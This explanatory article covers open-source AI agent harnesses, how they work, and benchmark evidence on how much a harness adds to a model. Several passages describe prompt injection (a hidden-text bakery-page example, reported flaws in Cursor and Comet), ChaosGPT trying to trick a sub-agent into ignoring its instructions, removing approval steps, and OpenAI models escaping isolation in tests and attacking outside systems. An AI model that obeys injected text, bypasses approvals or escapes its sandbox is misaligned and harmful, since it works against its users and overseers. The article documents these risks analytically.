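# Open-Sourcing Autonomous AI Agents: Whether to Publish the Code, and Who Can Use It

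## What is published when an AI agent is open-sourced?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works towards a goal over many steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or a file editor, and no person dictates each step. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it sends it instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, feeds back the results and repeats the process. Engineers call this software the harness, and some authors call it a scaffold.

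Developers often publish a harness for free on the code-sharing website GitHub, under a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. An agent is open-source if its harness is public on these terms, whatever model it uses. The practice drew wide attention in the spring of 2023 with Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. People have argued since then about whether such releases make the world safer or more dangerous. They focused in 2023 on ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT that someone had told to destroy humanity, and in 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread well beyond programmers.

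Publishing an agent's code seldom means publishing the whole agent. In Auto-GPT's case the model never left OpenAI's servers.

### The parts of an agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, starts by defining an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

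The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed during training. People can use a closed model such as GPT-4 only through the servers of its developer or a partner. Programs send it requests and receive answers through a paid connection called an API. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without going through the developer.

De Macedo sets four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, and give the model tools for perceiving and changing something outside itself. It must also manage what goes into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and contain at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the same software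 into eight components and illustrate them with an agent that does research on the web. Its tools let it search, open pages, extract text from PDFs and write notes. Its memory keeps the list of sources and the findings from one step to the next. Its permissions let it search and read automatically, but the harness halts for the user's approval before the agent signs in, uploads a file or submits a form.

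Each part can be open or closed independently of the others. Google published the code of Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, but kept the Gemini models behind it closed. Alibaba then adapted that code to its own open-weight Qwen models. Auto-GPT's published code includes the tool that writes files, but its tool for reading text aloud calls ElevenLabs, a company that generates the speech on its own servers. Auto-GPT stores its memory in a file on the user's disk by default, but the user can switch to Pinecone, a commercial database that keeps the agent's notes on Pinecone's machines.

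Permissions and the approval step can differ in the same way. In a published harness, anyone can read which actions need consent and delete the requirement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI runs on its own computers, also stops for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Its users cannot change which steps require approval.

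### One goal through Auto-GPT's loop

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). The code's MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the program as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Richards published a set of prompts and the software to send them, some 7,300 lines by the count in *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 article in the Latent Space newsletter. He had not trained a model, and running the code required an OpenAI account with billing set up. The README (the project's instructions on GitHub) for *Auto-GPT* also describes a mode that used only the older GPT-3.5, for people to whom OpenAI had not yet given access to GPT-4.

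*Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a 2023 explainer by the investor Sequoia Capital, uses the example goal of planning a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns. A parent could give this goal to Auto-GPT.

The parent types a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals. The harness pastes these into a long fixed prompt. The prompt also contains some rules, a numbered list of twenty commands (such as search Google, browse a website, write to a file, send a tweet or start another agent) and the exact format the answer must follow.

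The harness sends all this to GPT-4 over the API. GPT-4 replies in structured text with some reasoning, a plan written as a short task list (find a venue, find a cake, draft the invitation), a criticism of that plan, and one command with its details, perhaps a Google search for bakeries that make unicorn cakes. In the variant that Sequoia Capital described, the harness then makes a second call to ask, in effect, whether the proposed action is a good one.

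Next the harness picks the command out of the reply, prints it on the screen and waits. The parent can type "y" to authorise it, "y -5" to authorise the next five commands, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model. After a "y", the harness runs the search. This step uses ordinary code on the parent's own computer and doesn't involve GPT-4.

The harness stores the search results in memory, adds them to the running record and calls GPT-4 again, sending the goal, the list of commands and as much of the record as will fit. GPT-4 might then reply with the command to browse a website and the address of the first bakery. This repeats until GPT-4 replies with the "task complete" command or the parent stops the program.

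GPT-4 kept nothing from one call to the next. It seemed like a single worker pursuing a project because the harness sent it the accumulated text again with every call, and OpenAI charged for that text each time. In 2023 the price was $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A step with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 15 cents, and a hundred such steps cost $15.

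The fixed prompt included instructions to make decisions "without seeking user assistance" and to avoid strategies with legal complications. The model could disregard these instructions because they were only English text. The pause for a "y" was written into the code, so GPT-4 could not get past it by generating text. This makes the pause a control in de Macedo's sense, and a much stronger safeguard than the instruction about legal complications.

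### Continuous mode

A user could remove the pause by adding "--continuous" to the command that started the program. Auto-GPT's developers marked this mode with a skull in the README and advised against using it, because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The project's later user guide includes the same warning. The user could stop the program by pressing Ctrl+C.

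That switch only made fully automatic running available to people who could copy a command but not edit the code. The MIT licence allowed anyone to delete the approval step, and a programmer could have done so easily. Some controls were outside the release and applied whichever mode the user chose. GPT-4 could still refuse a request, and OpenAI could still cancel an account.

### BabyAGI, a loop in 140 lines

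BabyAGI appeared on GitHub three days after Auto-GPT. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture capitalist who described himself as new to open source. His README for *babyagi* says the script is 140 lines long, with 105 lines of working code and the rest comments and blanks. The script runs in an endless loop. It takes the first task from a list, sends it to OpenAI's model, and stores the answer in Pinecone. It then asks the model to write new tasks based on that answer and to put the list in order.

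This first version had no tools, and Kahn noted that it did not carry out its own answers. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a tutorial from a company that makes software for building agents, shows that without tools the program produces a sensible list of tasks but no concrete results. Asked to plan the unicorn party, it would have written about ordering a cake but not ordered one. By de Macedo's test it was not yet a harness, because it could not change anything outside itself. Other developers, including LangChain's, soon published versions that could act on the internet.

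BabyAGI matters here mainly because it is small. Withholding code is hard to use as a way of keeping a loop out of circulation when an investor can write it in his spare time, and a working agent still needs little code. Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent, a working coding harness of 2026 with a core of roughly 100 lines, and print their own 90-line skeleton for others to copy. They found that most of the extra code in large harnesses deals with matters such as safety, error recovery, cost and the user interface.

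### Sandboxes and prompt injection

Arguments about publication often refer to sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach or damage. Auto-GPT's README gave commands for running the agent inside Docker, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, and recommended a virtual machine (a simulated computer) for tasks that needed high security. Both were optional. Practice still varied in 2026. In the sample of Barbaste and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI came with sandboxes for three operating systems, while the open-source agents Aider and Pi had none, in Pi's case by design.

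Gertler and colleagues insist on distinguishing sandboxes from permissions. The sandbox sets the outer boundary, and permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking for approval. An agent in a perfectly sound sandbox can still destroy all the work in its own project folder, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. Suppose one of the bakery pages contains a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system to open the user's saved notes and post them in a tweet. The harness copies the page's text into the context window, alongside the parent's goal. The model receives all of it as text and has no reliable way to distinguish the parent's instructions from those on the page. If its next two replies name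 the commands for reading a file and then sending a tweet, the harness will run both. A parent who approves each step could notice. In continuous mode nobody reviews the steps, and a sandbox that leaves the internet connection open would not stop the tweet.

A harness mixes instructions with data in one context window, whether or not its code is public, so an agent can treat data as commands. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability of this kind in Cursor, a commercial coding agent, when a connector gave it access to databases at the company Supabase. Text submitted by outside users reached the agent by the same route as trusted commands, and the agent could act on it with its full authority. Staufer and colleagues record that in 2025 security researchers found ways to make Comet, Perplexity's closed browser agent, treat the content of malicious web pages as commands.

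### Four arrangements

The model and the harness can each be open or closed, and either the user or a company can run the agent, so the phrase "open-source agent" covers arrangements that divide power between users and companies in quite different ways. An agent is self-hosted if it runs on a computer or server that its user controls, and hosted if it runs on a company's servers and people reach it through a website or an app.

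| Arrangement | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can run it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed code run by its developer (ChatGPT Agent) | The developer | The developer; users get settings | Anyone whose account the developer accepts | The user, for one task; the developer, for everyone |
| Open code calling a closed model (Auto-GPT in 2023) | Anyone, for the harness; only the model's developer, for the model | Anyone, for the harness, including its approval step; only the model's developer, for the model | Anyone with a computer, an API key and money for the calls | The user; the model's developer, by refusing the key. The harness's author cannot |
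| Open code with an open-weight model (Qwen Code with a downloaded Qwen model) | Anyone, for the harness; anyone can also inspect the weights, though they do not read like code | Anyone, for both | Anyone with strong enough hardware | Whoever controls the machine |
| Open code offered as a hosted service (AutoGPT's cloud platform) | Anyone, for the published code; only the operator can see what the server really runs | The operator, for the service; others, for their own copies | Account holders, for the service; anyone able to install it, for a copy | The user, for one agent; the operator, for the whole service, but not for copies elsewhere |

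In the second row, the model's developer can cut off the model for every unmodified copy. Barbaste and colleagues report that on 18 June 2026 Google ended the service behind Gemini CLI for consumers but kept it for holders of enterprise licences. The code remained public, but consumers' copies lost access to their model. The developer has less control once somebody rewrites the harness for a model that people can download, as Alibaba did. The investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn in April 2023 that agents might someday use free, open models as capable as GPT-4. By mid-2026, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance were all publishing harnesses to go with their open-weight models.

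The fourth row needs a qualification about licences. According to its current documentation, AutoGPT offers the same platform as a cloud service and as a package for self-hosting. Most of the project's repository is still under the MIT licence, but the platform itself is under the Polyform Shield licence. Richards (2024) explained in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* that this second licence forbids use in a competing product, for example selling outsiders direct access to the platform. Anyone can read the platform's code, but its use is restricted, so on a strict definition it is not open source. AgentGPT, a 2023 website with its own public code, is an earlier example of the hosted form.

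The older code is still available, though the project has moved on. Programmers at Textualization keep a separate copy, *AutoGPT-Classic*, with a notice that it has no connection with the company behind AutoGPT and receives no security updates. Richards cannot recall or repair that copy.

Some products fit none of the four rows. Claude Code and Google's newer Antigravity CLI are closed programs that run on the user's own machine and call a closed model hosted elsewhere. Closed source code can still be exposed, as Claude Code's was in March 2026. A community project called Claw Code soon rebuilt its design in two other programming languages, and within days it had about 100,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

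### How common publication has become

In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report more than 100 open-source agent frameworks on GitHub as of October 2025, with over 400,000 stars and 70,000 copies between them. These frameworks are sets of components for building agents, not finished agents. The 1,575 agent projects that the same researchers collected are a better guide to the number of finished agents, though a project needed only more than ten stars and five copies to be included.

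Publication is much rarer among the products that most people encounter. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents that work with little set-up and found 23 fully closed. The other seven had a public harness or framework, including Codex, Gemini CLI and ByteDance's Agent TARS. Nearly all of the 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most of the seven probably belong in the second row of the table.

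Coding agents are the exception. In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues analyzed eleven coding harnesses, ten of which had public code. That is unsurprising in a study of source code, so their list of fifteen other significant coding harnesses is fairer evidence. Eight of those were open. The most popular were Hermes, from the company Nous Research, with about 212,000 stars, and OpenCode, with about 184,000, although closed programs collect no stars, and stars measure interest and are weak evidence of use.

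Not all large American companies are moving towards openness. Google developed Gemini CLI in public until it had about 105,000 GitHub stars, then replaced it with Antigravity CLI, whose source it has not published. The Gemini CLI code carries the Apache licence, which, like the MIT licence, lets anyone keep using and changing the copies already released.

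## How much does the agent code add to the model behind it?

If an agent's harness, the code around the model, adds a lot to the model's ability, publishing it could give everyone a much stronger tool. If most of the agent's ability comes from the model, people who download the code gain little beyond what they could get by running the same model in another harness. Researchers can measure the harness's contribution by keeping the model fixed, changing the harness and counting how many tasks the agent completes.

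Free agent loops of about a hundred lines already exist, so a developer who withholds a harness withholds only what it adds to one of them, such as extra tools, lengthy standing instructions or a way of shortening old conversations. The useful comparison when deciding whether to publish an elaborate harness is therefore with a minimal free one.

### Early harnesses added a lot

Gertler and colleagues want developers to disclose their harnesses because harnesses change results so much, and they collect some of the largest effects. SWE-bench is a family of tests in which an agent must fix real problems that users reported in software projects. On one version, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in an early harness that retrieved text for the model, and 28.3% in a later harness called CodeR. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce published studies from their code and data. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard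 tasks in AutoGPT, and 21.5% in a harness written for that benchmark.

The harness seems to affect scores less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of SWE-bench tasks, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that gap may come from the difference between the two models. High scores leave less room for harnesses to differ. Developers also now train models together with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues note, so newer models may have learned behavior that early harnesses had to produce through prompts.

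### Seven models in three harnesses

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran seven models through the same three harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent, the tiny open harness described earlier, gives the model a command line as its only tool. It doesn't manage the context window, so an attempt ends if the conversation outgrows it. OpenCode is also open but much larger, and Claude Code is closed. Both add long instructions and separate tools for reading and editing files, and both shorten the conversation automatically.

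The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests decide whether a fix works. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which annotators had judged to need more than an hour of work. Four of them also attempted 447 others. Liu and Han cut the agents off from the internet because in early runs 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

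This table gives the percentage of the larger task set that each combination solved. Where a cell has two figures, the second is from a rerun with nothing changed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |

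Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 percentage points across the four models, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. The data for any single model are less precise and rule out only a gap of more than 5 points.

On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in two other agents, even though Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. It passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points. Liu and Han's intervals put that lead between 0 and 4 points, and it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

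So a programmer with access to Opus 5.5 and a very small free harness can fix nearly as many bugs as one using Anthropic's own product. By this evidence, the exposure of Claude Code's source in March 2026 gave outsiders little coding ability they didn't already have. Liu and Han also altered Claude Code itself, using the slightly older Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or going back to a release from a year earlier changed the number of hard tasks solved by at most one. They cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. Performance did not improve significantly over those releases, but token use nearly doubled.

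### Why a rerun is the right control

A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. In one study that Liu and Han cite, scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. If a researcher runs two harnesses once each and the second scores 4 points higher, the gap might therefore be due to chance. Rerunning one harness with the same model and tasks shows how large a gap chance produces, and the difference between harnesses has to be larger than that before the researcher can attribute it to the harness.

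On the hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, because some tasks went from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Liu and Han also looked for tasks that one harness reliably won. In 12 cases, two harnesses had different outcomes in both rounds. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases and the winner switched in 7, which is about what chance would give.

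The runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap by a standard test, so that run alone would have suggested a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

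Small task sets make this worse. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true gap of 13 points only about half the time, and researchers have drawn conclusions from fewer tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness changed GPT-4o's score by as much as 26.7 points on a test with simulated retail customers. The test had 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and chance alone could shift a score by two. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on a mobile-app benchmark with 50 tasks, where it completed one task (2%) in OpenCode and six (12%) in the commercial harness Cursor.

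### Real harness effects, and the cost of tokens

Liu and Han found some effects too large to be chance, but they went in different directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The likely reason is that when a reply from the model ran past the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Of OpenCode's attempts, 34 ended on a truncated reply, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit helped, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

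With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 percentage points on the hard tasks. OpenCode passed 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two were less than 2 points apart. A developer could not have predicted either result from the other.

The harness had a more visible effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much as one in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 and OpenCode 36, a gap that chance could explain. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800. But sending fewer tokens with each step does not always reduce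 the total. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern on fewer tasks. Between harnesses, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. An efficient free harness can therefore save users a lot of money even when it doesn't raise the pass rate, and users with a fixed budget can spend the savings on more attempts.

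### Studies that found much larger gaps

Two benchmarks from earlier in 2026 seem to contradict this. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks that included programming, data analysis and office work. The NanoBot harness averaged 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared five harnesses on 350 coding tasks. The best and worst harnesses differed by 27.4 points with the model Qwen 3.6-flash and by 12.5 points with GLM 5.1.

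Liu and Han object that both studies ran each combination only once, so chance widens the gap between the best and the worst, and that the harnesses may have had unequal connections to the test. A general assistant such as OpenClaw does not produce its work in the form SWE-bench requires, so researchers have to write an adapter. Zheng and colleagues first tried a minimal one, which required the model to write its changes as a patch, a strict format in which one wrong line number can make the whole answer unusable. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 scored 19.1%. They then wrote a fuller adapter that let the agent edit the files directly and collected the changes afterwards, and the same harness and model scored 73.4%. A researcher who connected one harness well and another badly could easily mistake the resulting gap in scores for a difference in quality between the harnesses.

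These objections weaken the two figures but do not fully explain them. Zheng and colleagues used full adapters in their main comparison. In a later version of the study, they ran seven harnesses three times each, and the widest gap, again with Qwen 3.6-flash, was still 24.3 points. In *Harness-Bench*, each harness's average covered 848 attempts, so chance can explain little of the gap. The overall score depends partly on another AI model's marks for how the agent worked, but NanoBot still led OpenClaw by 21.6 points on task completion alone.

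A better reason not to treat these numbers as the value of a harness is that they measure the gap between the best harness and the worst, and a bad harness can waste ability the model already has. Someone considering a newly published harness has better alternatives than the worst one. In Zheng and colleagues' later runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the worst harness was about 10 points behind the best, but the top three (Hermes, OpenClaw and nanobot), which anyone can download, were within 2.1 points of one another.

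The ranking of the harnesses is also unstable. In a later version of their benchmark, Yao and colleagues used 300 tasks, ten models and newer releases of the harnesses. On the general tasks, OpenClaw outscored Nanobot with nine of the ten models, although Nanobot had ranked first and OpenClaw last in the first version.

### Models usually differ more than harnesses

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built with more than 250 experts, draws its tasks from projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed. In Liu and Han's comparison of its results, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. The comparison slightly favors models, because twelve scores will usually spread more widely than five. Most combinations also ran only once. The spread across harnesses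 can exceed 4.9 points, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7, where three harnesses spanned 7.2 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 0.3% for harnesses. The models' share would change with a stronger or weaker set of models, but the harnesses' share is tiny in any case. Harnesses again differed more in cost than in success. The model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi, an open harness.

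### Small models and poor matches

Published code may help most where the model is weak. In the later version of *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.0 in OpenCode and 71.5 in another open harness, Goose. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose, partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose did not offer. Other models in the same position read the files through the command line. Liu and Han also cite a study in which better management of the context window nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens. So people who run small open-weight models on their own machines have the most to gain when someone else publishes a carefully built harness.

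Strong models can also do worse in some harnesses. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of office-style work across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code but 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than a point across four harnesses. Training is one explanation, since another study that Liu and Han cite found that models fine-tuned in one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Developers know about the problem, and DeepSeek describes its model's performance as robust across harnesses in its own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), but Zheng and colleagues measured scores from 71.5% to 81.7% for that model.

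### Beyond coding

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a command line is already a very powerful tool. Liu and Han also tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis and found no consistent winner, but they used a single model. Results in other fields are more mixed, and some of the gains are large.

*SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the analysis of biological data that records where in a tissue each measurement was made. The model answered 38.4% correctly in a slightly modified minimal harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch. The advantage was mostly in tasks that took many steps and intermediate programs. Latch's gain of 23 points over the minimal harness is much larger than Liu and Han's 0.2, and suggests that a harness suited to a particular kind of scientific work could help much more than another general one.

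*PatentAgentBench* (2026) found that when Opus 5 searched for grounds to invalidate a patent, its recall of relevant documents was 26.3 points higher in Hermes than in Claude Code. But Claude Code produced more usable patent drafts, so neither harness was better for patent work overall. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) suggests that engineering simulation does not need specialised agent code. The best of four ordinary coding agents matched or beat the specialised agent on every benchmark tried, scoring 100% against 91.7% on one of them. However, the specialised agents' scores came from their original papers, so the comparison did not hold the model fixed, and picking the best of four biases the result towards the general agents.

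Harness choice may matter more on the web. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models matched across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.85 on the hard tasks of CORE-Bench but 0.15 on a web-browsing test, with a wide margin of error. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a study by Starace that found gaps of up to 28 points between harnesses running the same model on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

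Extra ability would worry people most in cybersecurity, where the published evidence is thin. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) kept one model fixed on 33 security challenges. The best single harness solved 15, four harnesses between them solved 17, and a system in which different harnesses shared their findings solved 19. The developers were testing their own system. Four harnesses also get four attempts, so they would probably solve more challenges than a single harness even if all four were identical. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) attributes some differences between agents to the harness and others to the model, but it compared whole products, so any single component's contribution is hard to estimate. Whether a public harness gives attackers anything beyond what they already have is a separate question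 of marginal risk.

A harness can also change what an agent tends to do. Gertler and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped isolation during internal security tests and compromised outside systems. In a test that OpenAI developed afterwards, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the company's product harness, with its instructions, instead of the research set-up. This is OpenAI's own preliminary figure from one test. If it holds more widely, a good public harness could make agents more restrained as well as more capable, although anyone who downloads the code can remove the restraints.

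### Long research projects

A bug fix takes an agent minutes or hours, but on tasks that last days, a harness has more chances to lose instructions, waste money or let the model settle on a bad plan. Gertler and colleagues describe one model that received the same prompt in two set-ups. As a single agent, it produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. In a fuller harness with several agents, it produced a working game in 6 hours for $200. Because the second run cost 22 times as much, the example doesn't show whether the better result came from better organisation or more effort.

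In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credit and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

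The two agents did the engineering well. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But their research judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, and both responded to damning AI reviews by adding caveats instead of starting again.

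The harness may have caused some of these failures. Both agents ignored page limits and other rules that they had acknowledged earlier, which the researchers attribute partly to the way the harness shortened old conversations. A bug in OpenClaw also forced 14 restarts in one project and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt the restarts mattered much, because the project with more of them failed in the same ways as the other. But two-thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought limitations of the harness might explain a failed run.

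To check, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness made for it. Most of the same failures recurred. This agent found better data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days. Because the check changed both the model and the harness, and covered only one project, it can't show how much each contributed to the failures. After their pilot runs, the researchers had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw set-up, with limited success.

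The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Anthropic has also released two newer models than the one they tested, Opus 5 and 5.5. The two projects don't settle whether the obstacle to long, open-ended work lies in the model or in the code around it. If it lies in the model, publishing another general harness changes little, but if a better harness could remove it, publishing that harness would give others far more capability than publishing any of the coding harnesses Liu and Han compared.

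## Does releasing agents early make later ones safer?

Even a good harness could not make the models of 2023 very dangerous. Some people who worried about AI risk concluded that 2023 was the right time to release agents. They argued that if agents failed while they could do little harm, developers and governments might fix the problems before much stronger models arrived. Critics answered that early releases could also bring strong agents sooner.

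### The agent-overhang argument

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AutoGPT*, called the danger of waiting an agent overhang. The term describes a stock of unused agent ability, which builds up if developers keep improving models that nobody runs as agents. Somebody who then wrote a good harness could release all of it suddenly. His reasoning has four premises:

1. People will turn language models into agents, and nobody can stop them.
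2. Agents running on the models of 2023 can do only limited damage, but agents running on later models could do far more.
3. If people build agents now, the agents' abilities will grow gradually, and small failures will come before disastrous ones.
4. People will treat the small failures as warnings and correct their errors in time.

He concluded that it was better to turn current models into agents immediately. He would have preferred that models never became agents, but Auto-GPT had just shown that people would write code to turn any available model into one. In an earlier newsletter, he had written that if a program as simple as Auto-GPT already threatened humanity's survival, an early close call was probably the only hope.

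A laboratory could run its models as agents in private, so this argument doesn't require a public licence. Publishing the code lets many more people try strange things with the agents, often in public.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Mowshowitz offered only as a hope. In the same essay, he was pessimistic about it. He expected safety testers to find behavior that everyone had previously called a reason not to release a model, and developers to add some safeguards, relax their standards and release it anyway. To make this harder, he asked people to say in advance what would alarm them. One candidate was an agent that makes a profit on its own, with no tight limit on the amount.

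Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discussed, doubted that programs like Auto-GPT were agents in the sense that matters. She thought a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and a goal that stays fixed as its understanding changes, and she did not expect either in the 2020s. If she was right, failures of Auto-GPT would teach people little about dangerous agents. Mowshowitz thought years of tinkering by the whole internet could supply what was missing, because a working agent would be so profitable.

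### ChaosGPT

About a week after Auto-GPT appeared, someone started a copy called ChaosGPT in continuous mode and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes the video of the run. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device, and planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching. By the time of the article, its only effect on the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

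People on both sides of the argument cited the ChaosGPT run. Mowshowitz thought it showed, with little harm done, why an AI would want to destroy humanity, which is that some human would tell it to. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do harm, but treated it as a warning about malicious individuals and about programs that reduce human oversight.

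The run is strong evidence for the first two premises, since someone tried the worst instruction available almost immediately and the damage was negligible. It is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise, because a harmless failure can reassure people as easily as alarm them. One supporter of early release hoped the video would greatly increase public concern. But when a member of Auto-GPT's chat group posted it and commented that it was not funny, VICE's writer disagreed.

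OpenAI could also have easily stopped ChaosGPT by closing its account, since the agent ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Another participant in the 2023 debate saw this as an advantage of agents like Auto-GPT, because one might cause a disaster bad enough to frighten governments while a company could still cut it off. An agent running on an open-weight model would not depend on a company in this way.

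### What Christiano proposed to share

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more limited case in July 2023. He had helped set up ARC Evals, a team that tested whether models could do dangerous things when run as agents. The team asked him to explain publicly why he wanted it to share more of its work.

He proposed sharing the team's test tasks and the frameworks for running them, the results for particular agents, and descriptions of what those agents did well and badly. He also included details of agent design that might slightly improve on the best existing agents, if the team could not easily separate them from the results. This is much less than publishing all agent code, but ARC Evals was even more cautious. Its report on GPT-4 and Claude, which came out at about the same time, left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually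 be considerably more open.

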